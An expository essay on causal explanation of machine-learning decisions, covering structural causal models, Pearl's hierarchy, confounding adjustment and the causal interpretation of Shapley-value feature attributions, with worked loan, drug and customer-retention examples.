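# Causality in explanations of machine decisions, and what a causal account needs beyond prediction

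## What does it mean to give the causes of a machine's decision?

Lenders, insurers and hospitals use computer programs that learn from past records to score new cases. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretable machine learning, try to make the results understandable to the people who use these programs and to the people the results affect. Most of their methods are meant to answer "why" questions, and answering such a question usually means giving causes.

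Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, the bank's program gives her application a high risk score, and the bank refuses her. When she asks why, she may want to know which entries on her form raised the score, what, if anything, about people in her position leads them to default, or what she could do to get approved next year. An engineer at the bank might take "why" as a question about the intermediate calculations that turned her form into the score. Each of these questions can have a correct answer, and the answers may differ.

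The bank's program is a predictive model, a function that its builders have fitted to past cases so that it predicts an outcome from features, which are recorded facts such as income or years at an address. The outcome is the event in the world, here a default, and the output is the score the model returns. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) describes the usual way of fitting such a model. A training procedure searches a large class of possible functions and picks the one whose outputs differ least, on average, from the true outcomes in the records, using no other criterion. The refused applicant will never have an outcome to compare with the output, because a person who gets no loan cannot default on it.

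### The world and the program

The applicant's question involves two causal systems. One is the world in which people earn, borrow, move house and sometimes default, which produces the records the bank uses to train its program. The other is the program itself, which calculates a score from a form. Watson observes that everyone in the field wants faithful explanations, but few say whether they mean faithful to the model or to the system it represents.

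In Watson's example, a diagnostic program diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor want to know why. Suppose they enter an invented patient who matches Jack in everything except a lower heart rate, and the program no longer diagnoses the disease. They have found a cause of the output, but they have not yet learned anything about Jack's body. Heart rate may only be a stand-in for some unobserved mechanism that drives the disease, and a person with all of Jack's other readings and a different heart rate may be biologically impossible. Even if the program predicted perfectly, this test would not show what causes the disease. A doctor could also describe correctly how the disease develops but be wrong about the program, which may respond to something incidental.

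The same goes for the loan. "Your score was high because you have moved three times" may be right about how the program produced the score, but it is wrong about why borrowers default if insecure work causes the defaults and frequent moves merely accompany it.

Causes are also much easier to find in a program than in the world. In the world, past patterns may not continue, hidden common causes may produce misleading patterns, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Watson points out that none of these obstacles applies to a fixed, deterministic program that is easy to query, because an investigator can change each input and observe the output. Watson calls causal inference at this level trivial but concedes that the conditions may not hold. They often don't, since applicants cannot query a bank's program at will and many language models choose their words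 partly at random. Testing the inputs also reveals little about how the program gets from an application form to a score.

The separation is between questions, because the program is itself part of the world. Its training data comes from the world, and refusing a loan can have consequences there, such as the failure of the business the loan was meant to save.

### Structural causal models

Both systems fit the same mathematical description. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as having four parts:

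- a set of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set of variables V that the model accounts for;
- one function for each variable in V, written vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), which yields its value from its direct causes paᵢ (its "parents") and from background factors uᵢ;
- a probability distribution over U.

The arrow in the formula runs one way. The causes fix the effect, and changing the effect by hand does nothing to the causes.

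Their worked example has three such variables: a symptom Z, a drug X and survival Y. The background variables include R, a natural resistance to the disease that a quarter of the population has. The functions are as follows.

- Z ← f(R, U_Z): only resistant patients develop the symptom, and 95% of them do.
- X ← f(Z, U_X): physicians treat the symptom. Nine times in ten they give the drug to a patient who has it and withhold it from one who does not; otherwise they do the reverse.
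- Y ← f(X, R, U_Y): with the drug, resistant patients survive and the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others.

In records from this population, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to save lives. Suppose that a health official gives it to everybody. The model represents this as an intervention, written do(X = 1), which replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. Taking the drug then no longer depends on the symptom that used to prompt it. Survival is 25% under this intervention and 40% under do(X = 0), where nobody gets the drug, so on average the drug lowers survival.

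Resistance explains the reversal. It makes people more likely to take the drug, through its effect on the symptom, and also more likely to survive, so taking the drug and surviving are associated in the records regardless of the drug's effect. A common cause like this is called a confounder. About 74% of those who took the drug were resistant, compared with about 5% of those who did not, and the comparison of survival rates mostly reflects that difference.

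A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, we can ask whether patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. To calculate this, we keep only the background conditions compatible with what happened to them, set X to 1 (treatment), and recompute Y (the outcome). About 2% would have lived, namely the resistant patients who were unlucky without treatment. No experiment could confirm this figure, because patients who have died can't be treated.

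All of this is easy because the example comes with its equations. Real investigators seldom have them, so causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*).

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on three levels, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where one observes x. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets x. A counterfactual concerns P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. At each level, one can ask about the bank's borrowers or about its program.

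| Level | A question about the world | A question about the program |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people with short credit histories default more often? | Do people with short credit histories get higher risk scores? |
| Intervention | If the bank cut its interest rate for all borrowers, would fewer default? | If an engineer set the credit-history field to ten years on every form, how would the scores change? |
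| Counterfactual | This borrower lost his job and defaulted. Would he have repaid had he kept it? | The program scored this applicant as high-risk. Would it have done so had her form shown a higher income? |

Questions about the world get harder at each level. Records can answer associational questions. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, interventional probabilities require a randomised trial or a causal model, and counterfactual probabilities can be computed only with structural equations or some knowledge of their properties. For a program, the interventional and counterfactual levels nearly merge because its code is already a full set of structural equations. An engineer can rerun the program on the same form with one field changed and everything else held fixed, including any random draws, and see what would have happened.

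The last question in the table is deliberately worded "had her form shown a higher income" rather than "had she earned more". The first wording concerns only a number in a field, whereas a better-paid job would probably have changed her savings and address as well.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts the questions of explainable AI differently, by whether they concern the data, the model's workings or a single decision. Each kind is matched to one of Pearl's levels, with association for data, intervention for the model and counterfactuals for decisions. As the table suggests, the two classifications are better kept separate, since every level applies to either system. Karimi also offers a proof that access to the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering all such questions completely, but grants that practice can only approximate this ideal. Whether the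 model is sufficient depends on what it covers. A perfect model of how borrowers come to default contains nothing about a bank's program unless the program is one of its variables. The proof that the model is necessary follows almost directly from an assumption that any two candidate models would give different answers to at least one of the questions. Karimi's demand that a method of explanation specify the causal model it is supposed to match is still useful.

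### Causes as things that make a difference

The philosopher James Woodward based his account of explanation on intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents his view that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An explanation of E shows how E would have differed if its causes had taken other values. This test rules out statements that are true but irrelevant. If a man takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant, the pills don't explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, an applicant's recorded marital status is irrelevant to her score if no change to that entry would alter the score.

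Not every manipulation counts as an intervention. Low atmospheric pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. The correlation disappears if someone sets the barometer needle at random, but persists if they check the air pressure first and set the needle to match. In a drug trial, being given a pill can help patients through their expectations even when the drug itself does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists conditions that exclude such cases. To test whether C causes E, the manipulation alone must fix the value of C. It must affect E only through C, must not itself result from anything that influences E by another path, and must leave the other causes of E unchanged.

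Critics call the account circular because these conditions use causal terms. The account does give up on defining causation in non-causal terms. But an experimenter testing whether C causes E needs causal knowledge about the manipulation, and can have it without already knowing whether C causes E. Otherwise, nobody could learn a cause by experiment.

Watson turns Woodward's account into three requirements for explaining a prediction. The explanation must be at least approximately true of the model. It must yield the actual output when the features take their actual values. It must also identify a change to the features that would have led to a different output, and give that output correctly. Many such explanations will hold only for a limited range of feature values, just as Hooke's law holds for a spring only until it is stretched too far. For example, the claim that more income lowers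 the score may hold for modest incomes but not for very large ones.

### Reasons that justify and causes that produce

People also answer "why?" by giving reasons, but a reason can support a decision without having played any part in it. Philosophers of action distinguish reasons that favour an act from reasons that move someone to perform it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister has a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce obesity among children. But a corrupt minister may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person may have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. He took the difference to be that the reason acted on causes the action.

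The distinction between justifying a decision and giving its cause applies to programs too, whether or not they have motives. Suppose the bank's letter cites the applicant's short credit history, her history is indeed short, and the bank's written policy treats this as sufficient grounds for refusal. The letter then justifies the decision. But it does not identify what produced the score if the program would have returned the same score for a long history and a different one for another postcode. Woodward's test distinguishes cause from justification by changing the cited factor, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes. A later section applies the same distinction to language models' explanations of their own answers.

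### What there is to manipulate inside a network

So far this section has described a program only by its inputs and output. Many current programs, including language models, are neural networks. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. A typical unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The resulting number is called an activation, and the next layer uses it as input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. In a language model, the input is text converted to numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text.

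Karimi treats such a network as itself a structural causal model. The layers and outputs are the variables the model explains, and the input and any randomness are background conditions. A researcher intervenes on an activation by overwriting it with a chosen value and letting the later layers compute as usual. Every equation in the network can be inspected, which is not possible for the systems epidemiologists study, but a large network has billions of components, and a list of them would not help an applicant understand the decision. Some philosophers have made a related objection to Woodward's account in general, that it seems bound to rank the most detailed description above any simpler one because the most detailed description answers the most what-if questions. For networks, Karimi proposes grouping the small components into larger causal variables that a person can understand.

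## What does a causal account need that a predictive model lacks?

A bank has only records of what happened, not the equations that describe what causes borrowers to default. Systems with quite different causes can produce identical records.

### Two systems with the same records

Suppose a bank records two variables for each customer every month. X is 1 if the current account was overdrawn, and Y is 1 if the customer missed a loan payment. An overdraft could cause a missed payment by making the payment bounce, and a missed payment could cause an overdraft if the late fee pushes the balance below zero. The two systems below are invented, with unrealistically high rates to keep the arithmetic simple.

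- In system A, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value.
- In system B, Y is the fair coin, and X copies Y with probability 0.8.

In A, half of the customers are overdrawn and 80% of those miss a payment, so 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all customers do both. In B, half miss a payment and 80% of those are overdrawn, which again makes 0.4. The other combinations agree as well, and both systems produce this table:

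| | Missed payment (Y = 1) | Payment made (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Not overdrawn (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A predictive model fitted to these records estimates P(Y = 1 | X = 1) as 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in either system. A program that predicts a missed payment for every overdrawn customer, and for nobody else, is right 80% of the time in both. Any other predictor also scores the same in A as in B, because its score depends only on the four numbers in the table.

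The systems differ once somebody intervenes. If every account were forced into overdraft, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) would be 0.8 in A, where Y still copies X, and 0.5 in B, where X has no influence on Y. A bank would be more interested in topping up accounts so that none is overdrawn, which would cut missed payments from 50% to 20% in A and have no effect in B.

Dates would help a little. If the bank knew that overdrafts always came before missed payments, it could rule out B, but it still could not conclude that overdrafts cause missed payments. A household's general circumstances could cause both. They could act like a weighted four-sided die with one cell of the table on each face, so that a single roll decides both whether the household overdraws and whether it misses a payment. The die would reproduce the records exactly, even though neither event affects the other.

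### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that the facts at one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never settle all the facts at a higher level. Their term for the exception is "collapse". The higher level collapses to the lower one for a given structural causal model if every other model of the same variables that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level.

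"Almost never" here means that a structural causal model drawn at random, from any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the possible models, has zero probability of being one in which a level collapses. There are exceptions. If X is a fair coin and Y copies it without error, records and experiments together determine every counterfactual. But there is no exception between the two lowest levels, because for every structural causal model there is another with the same associations and different effects of interventions. When the variables influence one another, a construction like the die produces this second model.

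An influence that leaves no trace in the records can hide a drug's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with four equally common kinds of patient. The first take the drug and recover, but would have recovered without it. The second take it and do not recover, and would not have recovered without it either. The third recover without it and would also have recovered with it. The fourth do not take it and do not recover, but would have recovered with it. In the records, half of those who took the drug recovered and so did half of those who did not, so the drug looks useless, but three quarters of all patients would recover if everybody took it.

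More data and higher accuracy do not help, because they only improve the estimate of the table, which is the same in both systems. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one specially constructed family of models, the information about interventions that is missing from even infinite observational data grows with the square of the system's size.

The theorem applies to an investigator who has not ruled out any causal hypothesis, so Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Their corollary is that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already put this as "no causes in, no causes out".

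### What has to be added

To give a causal account, the bank first needs variables that it has named and defined. "Financial stress" is not usable until someone specifies how to measure it. The bank also needs assumptions about which variables can affect which. Investigators often draw these as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out any direct influence.

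Then the bank must specify the intervention. It could prevent overdrafts by lending customers money or by rejecting any payment they cannot cover. Both policies set X to 0, but the second makes loan payments fail for a reason unrelated to the overdraft.

Finally, it needs an argument for identification, which shows that every structural causal model compatible with the assumptions and the records gives the same answer. If the bank assumes that overdrafts come first and share no causes with missed payments, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be 0.8. Without any such assumption, the records only limit the answer to between 0.4 and 0.9. The 40% of customers who were overdrawn and missed a payment would do the same under do(X = 1), because it changes nothing for them, and the 10% who were overdrawn and paid would still pay. The records don't show how the other half, who were not overdrawn, would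 respond.

### Randomised experiments

A randomised experiment replaces the usual equation for X with a random draw unrelated to anything else in the system. Suppose the bank draws lots to decide whose accounts to top up. In system A, 20% of the topped-up customers would miss a payment, against 50% of the others. In system B, 50% of both groups would. The bank does not need to know what else causes missed payments, because the lottery balances those causes between the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

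This is the most reliable of the routes, but its result applies only to the intervention the bank carried out and the customers who took part. A trial of top-ups does not show what a lower interest rate would do, and the effect of top-ups might change if customers came to expect them and stopped watching their balance. The bank also cannot assign people to lose their jobs, though job loss may be the cause it most wants to understand.

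### Adjusting for a confounder

Without an experiment, an investigator can sometimes calculate the same quantity from records by comparing like with like. This requires a suitable set of recorded variables Z. By Pearl's back-door criterion, Z is suitable if none of its members is an effect of X and if holding Z fixed blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. A path is any chain of arrows, followed in either direction, and the ones that enter X from behind carry the misleading associations. The back-door formula is then

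P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The calculation averages the outcome's rate at X = x within each group defined by Z, weighting each rate by the group's share of the whole population.

The drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues makes a good test, since the records there made a harmful drug look helpful. Nobody had recorded the confounder, natural resistance to the disease, but it affects the physicians' choices only through the symptom they treat, so it is enough to hold the symptom fixed. Their figures give these survival rates:

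| Patients | Share of population | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No symptom | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

The formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25 with the drug and 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.307 ≈ 0.40 without it. These are the true effects of the two interventions.

Every entry in the table is an ordinary conditional probability of the kind a predictive model estimates. But the model cannot supply the reason for grouping patients by the symptom rather than by something else, which comes from knowing how physicians prescribe. If physicians had also based prescriptions on a family history that they never recorded, the same calculation would give the wrong answer, and the records might not reveal the error. The method also fails if any group contains only treated or only untreated patients, because there is then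 nobody to compare them with.

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment would hide any effect the drug has through blood pressure. Holding a common effect of two variables fixed can create an association between them where there was none. If no set of recorded variables is suitable for adjustment, Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), may still yield a different formula from the graph.

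### Assumptions about noise and functional form

Some researchers instead restrict the kinds of equation they consider. For example, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite the result that observational data alone are enough to recover the whole model if all the equations are linear, the noise does not follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the background factors are independent of one another.

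For example, let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus the result of a coin toss, counted as 0 or 1. If we predict Y from X, the size of the possible error is the same whatever X was. If we predict X from Y, the size of the possible error depends on Y, because X must be 1 when Y is 1 but could be 3 or 4 when Y is 4. The noise is independent of the supposed cause only if we treat X as the cause, and on these assumptions that is the true direction. With normally distributed quantities, both directions fit equally well.

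They also fit equally well in the overdraft example. X and Y disagree a fifth of the time whatever the value of X, and also whatever the value of Y, so the noise doesn't indicate the direction. Even in favourable cases, a hidden confounder can undermine the method, which assumes there are none.

Other methods look for patterns of independence among three or more variables. They usually assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only when the causal structure makes them so. The drug whose only beneficiaries never take it would violate this assumption. Ibeling and Icard offer some reassurance by noting that, for any fixed graph, such violations have probability zero under a smooth distribution over the model's parameters. But several graphs often remain possible after these methods are applied. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, then X and Y become independent once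 Z is held fixed, and the same is true if Z causes both. Karimi acknowledges that even unlimited data may not be enough to distinguish such graphs without an intervention.

### What counterfactuals need beyond interventions

Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose half of the patients in each group of a drug trial survive. One explanation is that the drug does nothing. Another, from a model by Ibeling and Icard, is that half of all patients would survive only with the drug and the other half only without it. Every experiment on the drug and survival would give the same results under both explanations.

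If the drug does nothing, a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. Under the other explanation, this patient must belong to the half whom the drug kills, and would have survived without it. The probability that the drug caused the death is therefore 0 under the first explanation and 1 under the second. The trial can't show which is right because it only counts the survivors in each group, and the counterfactual depends on how the same person would respond both with and without the drug.

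Equal survival in the treated and untreated groups could mean that a drug does nothing, or that it saves some patients and kills as many others. To tell which, an investigator has to know or assume something about individual responses. If the drug never kills anyone who would have survived without it, equal survival means that it has no effect on survival. That assumption might be sensible for a vitamin but reckless for chemotherapy. Ibeling and Icard prove that if an assumption is strong enough to justify inferring counterfactuals from experiments in general, no statistical test could verify it, even in principle. Knowing the order of events does not remove the problem.

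The problem arises when a court asks whether a particular refusal caused a business to fail, but not when the question is about a program that an engineer can rerun.

### Karimi's claim about explanation

Researchers in explainable AI have no agreed way of telling a correct explanation from an incorrect one. To supply a standard, Karimi claims that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explanation.

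The sufficiency half of the theorem rests mostly on a definition. Karimi calls an answer accurate and complete if it coincides exactly with what the true model predicts, so anyone who has the true model has such answers, and little remains to be proved. Karimi replies to the charge of tautology by comparing the true model with the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor possible with full knowledge of the probabilities. Nobody has that classifier either, but it provides a standard for defining the errors of real ones. This is a fair defence of the definition as an ideal, but the theorem gives someone with a different idea of explanation no reason to adopt that definition.

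Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define an explanation relative to what the person asking considers possible, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) points out. An applicant who already knows that her credit history is short may therefore need a different explanation of the same score than one who doesn't, and the causal model alone does not determine which to give.

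Karimi's sufficiency theorem also assumes no unmeasured confounders. Someone who had the complete model would not need this assumption. The model in the drug example includes a resistance that nobody measures, and it still yields every answer. The assumption matters to people who have to infer a model from data. They most need the theorem's help, but they can rarely be sure that the assumption holds, and Karimi lists hidden common causes among the obstacles to causal discovery.

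The necessity half is too strong if taken literally. It claims that a model with any wrong equation, or a wrong distribution of background factors, must get at least one question wrong. Suppose one model sets Y to 1 when a fair coin lands heads, and another sets Y to 1 when it lands tails. Their equations differ, but they give the same probabilities at all three levels, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) says those levels contain all the causal information that a structural causal model entails. Only Karimi's assumption that any two models differ on at least one question excludes such pairs.

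Even with that repair, the result applies to someone who wants to answer every question at once, and people usually ask only one. The back-door calculation gave the average effect of the drug without the equation for survival or any measurement of resistance. Bareinboim and colleagues regard the search for a fully specified model as essentially hopeless in many practical settings, and say that virtually all approaches to causal inference work with partial knowledge. Karimi grants that correlational explanations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that a developer can make a classifier satisfy one statistical fairness condition on a fixed dataset without a causal model, but will generally need causal assumptions when several such requirements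 must hold together.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes a more sceptical view, denying that causal techniques "fix" explainable AI. Causal claims depend on assumptions about confounders, measurement and the class of models, and usually on experiments or something close to them, which are hard to provide for large neural networks. The paper argues that causal thinking changes what should count as an explanation. Associations found by the usual tools become hypotheses to test, and a stronger claim needs evidence that the relation holds under interventions and in different settings.

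These positions are compatible, since an ideal can be right even if no available method reaches it. But Afroogh and colleagues also recommend relying on outputs that experts have tested, whether or not anyone can explain them. Their example is paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Yet the clinical trials behind that record were interventions, so doctors have causal knowledge of what happens when patients take paracetamol, even without the complete model that Karimi's ideal requires.

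## Do feature attributions identify causes?

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output. The bank might tell the refused applicant that her short credit history added 22.5 points to her risk score and her income added 17.5. Whether these numbers identify causes depends on how the method calculates them, and on whether the reader is asking about the program or about the world.

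### Shapley values

The most popular attributions come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players. Explainable AI treats the features as the players and uses the rule to divide among them the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

Suppose the average score is 30 and the applicant's is 70, and the program uses only income and credit history. If we learn her income first, the expected score rises from 30 to 40, and learning her credit history then raises it to 70. If we learn her credit history first, the expected score rises to 45, and her income adds the other 25. Income therefore contributes 10 in one order and 25 in the other, and its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. Credit history gets the average of 30 and 15, which is 22.5, so the two values add up to the 40-point difference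 between her score and the average score.

With n features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that does not contain feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists four properties that only this rule satisfies together. First, the shares add up to the whole difference. Second, a feature that never changes v gets nothing. Third, two features that always change v by the same amount get equal shares. Fourth, if one program is a weighted sum of others, its shares are the same weighted sum of the others' shares.

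A Shapley value does not measure the size of an effect. Suppose the score falls by one point for every extra £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns the average. Her income then has a Shapley value of zero, although entering a different income would change her score. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, accept this result because, they argue, a typical value cannot explain why an output is unusual. But by Woodward's test, her income is still a cause of the score.

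### What to do with a dropped feature

Calculating v(S) requires an output for a form with missing entries, but the program accepts only complete forms. The method therefore fills the gaps with other people's values and averages the outputs. If it keeps the applicant's income and drops her postcode, conditional averaging takes postcodes from applicants with the same income, and marginal averaging takes them from all applicants. With R for the dropped features, v(S) is E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S] under conditional averaging and E[f(x_S, X_R)] under marginal averaging.

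The choice makes a difference only when the features are dependent, and it can then determine whether a feature appears to matter at all. Janzing and colleagues use the example of a program f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. The two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, as if a form included the same question twice and the program read only one of the answers.

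| Features kept | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | x₂, which equals x₁ | 1/2 |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

Under conditional averaging, x₂ contributes x₁ − 1/2 if it is added before x₁ and nothing if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when x₁ is 1 and −1/4 when x₁ is 0. Marginal averaging gives x₂ a value of 0 and gives x₁ the whole difference, x₁ − 1/2.

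The rule that a useless feature gets zero attribution applies to the value function v. Learning x₂ changes v here because it gives information about x₁, so conditional averaging can give x₂ a nonzero attribution without breaking the rule, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who in 2017 introduced the SHAP software for calculating Shapley values, treated conditional averaging as the ideal and marginal averaging as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averaging is the correct method, and that estimating the conditional average more closely makes the results worse.

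Their argument separates an applicant's real characteristics from the entries on her form. Normally the entries copy the characteristics. An intervention on the form breaks this link, because somebody types a value into one field and leaves the others as they were. The dropped entries keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves, so

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

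which is the marginal version of v(S). The back-door formula gives the same answer with the dropped entries as the adjustment set. Nobody needs to know how income and postcode affect each other in the world. It is enough that the entries on the form cause the output.

The main objection to marginal averaging is that it queries the program on forms that no applicant could submit. In the example, if the method keeps x₁ = 1, half of the forms it tries have x₂ = 0, a combination that never occurs. For a bank, it might try a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The training data contained no such forms, so the program's output for them may be arbitrary, but it still goes into the average. Heskes and colleagues cite work by Aas and colleagues, who found that marginal values can mislead when features are highly correlated, and by Frye and colleagues, who want explanations to use only combinations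 of values that occur in the data.

A second program, g(x₁, x₂) = x₂, returns the same output as f on every form that occurs. Conditional averaging gives the two programs identical attributions, while marginal averaging gives them opposite ones. Someone who cares only about outputs on real forms loses little by treating the programs as the same, but an engineer who wants to know which field the program reads has to distinguish them.

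So Janzing and colleagues seem to be right about what made the program return its output, although an attribution that rests mainly on impossible forms may be useless. Conditional averaging measures how much an observer can learn about the output from a feature. An auditor might want this measure when checking whether a bank's scores vary with ethnicity through other entries, even if the program has no field for ethnicity.

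### Correct for the program, wrong for the world

Both versions explain a program's output, and accurate predictions don't make either one an explanation of the outcome. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They fit a predictive model to eight recorded features and calculate SHAP values for its outputs. Because they wrote the equations that generate the customers, they can also compute how changing each feature affects renewals.

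| Feature | As it rises, the predicted chance of renewal | Its true effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rises | None |
| Discount | Falls | Slightly positive |
| Ad spend | Rises | None |
| Economy | Rises | Positive |

Discount, ad spend and bugs reported are the three most important features by SHAP value. The attributions describe the program correctly, since it predicts a higher chance of renewal for customers who report more bugs. A finance department can use these predictions as they are to forecast revenue. But a manager who acted on the attributions to keep customers would cut discounts and perhaps even welcome bugs.

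The mistakes about bugs and discounts both come from a confounder that the simulated company does not record, which is how much a customer needs the product. Customers who need it more are more likely to renew. They also use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are more likely to report the bugs they find. Running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely, but their need for the product outweighs this, and reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. Sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested. Between two customers with the same need, the one with the larger discount is more likely to renew.

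The model misleadingly credits ad spend with increasing renewals, even though the data include everything relevant. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily and to those who have just had an upgrade, both of which make renewal more likely. Because the fitting procedure favours simple models, it tends to rely on ad spend, which summarises these two causes, instead of the causes themselves. Dillon and colleagues think this error is more dangerous than the one about bugs, because it seems plausible that advertising keeps customers.

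The attribution for the state of the economy is correct because the simulation draws the economy independently of everything else. No other feature carries the same information, and no hidden variable affects both the economy and renewals, so its association with renewals equals its effect on them. An analyst with real data can check whether a feature is independent of the other recorded features, but not whether it is independent of unrecorded causes. If the company had set its discounts by lottery, the random assignment would have ensured that they were independent of both.

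For ad spend, the analyst can correct the estimate with double machine learning. One model predicts ad spend from its possible confounders, and another predicts renewal from the same confounders. The analyst then tests whether the two models' errors are correlated. Dillon and colleagues find no evidence that they are (p = 0.85), which is the correct answer. But they had to specify which features might confound ad spend, and the method could not correct the estimate for reported bugs as long as the customer's need was unrecorded.

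### Putting a causal graph into Shapley values

If a user can supply a graph of what causes what, the Shapley formula can include it. Heskes and colleagues still explain the program's output, but they model interventions in the world. Their v(S) is the expected output after someone sets the features in S to their actual values and the other features respond according to the graph.

In one example used to illustrate causal Shapley values, season affects temperature, and a program predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. Suppose the program adds 20 rentals for each degree above a yearly average of 10°C. On any day at 13°C, it predicts 60 more rentals than average, and marginal averaging attributes all 60 to temperature. Causal Shapley values also depend on the season, because 13°C is warm for winter and cool for early autumn. If the winter average is 4°C, the values are −60 for season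 and +120 for temperature. If the early autumn average is 14°C, they are +40 for season and +20 for temperature.

The season is credited with only half of its indirect effect because it comes before temperature in only half of the orders. A variant that counts only the orders in which causes precede effects would credit it with the whole amount, −120 in winter and +80 in autumn. Heskes and colleagues say the choice depends on context, since people sometimes blame the root cause and sometimes spread the blame.

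The graph matters because the correct attribution can differ even when the data are the same. Suppose a program takes season and temperature as inputs but predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone. Changing the temperature would not change the season, so causal Shapley values give temperature no credit. Conditional averaging cannot distinguish this case from the bicycle case and gives temperature a share of the credit in both.

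Even with a correct causal graph, causal Shapley values explain the model's output. In the retention simulation, the predictive model takes the number of reported bugs as a direct input, so these values would still attribute part of the output to it.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider the outcome being predicted rather than the model's output. In their example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast despite being told not to. Their equation is glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate eaten) + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise, and 15% of patients have the disease. If the reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a breakfast with 20 g of carbohydrate but about 21% after one with 60 g, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading.

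In this example, the carbohydrate a person eats at breakfast and whether they have diabetes are independent, but both affect glucose. Ordinary Shapley values count carbohydrate as evidence against diabetes, so a careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against it. The association appears only when the calculation holds glucose fixed.

To avoid this, cc-Shapley observes the feature under study but intervenes on the others, replacing the usual difference with E[Y | Xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]. When the glucose reading is set by intervention, breakfast and diabetes no longer affect it, so it doesn't create an association between them, and carbohydrate receives an attribution of zero. Martin and Haufe report that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give carbohydrate a misleading negative value.

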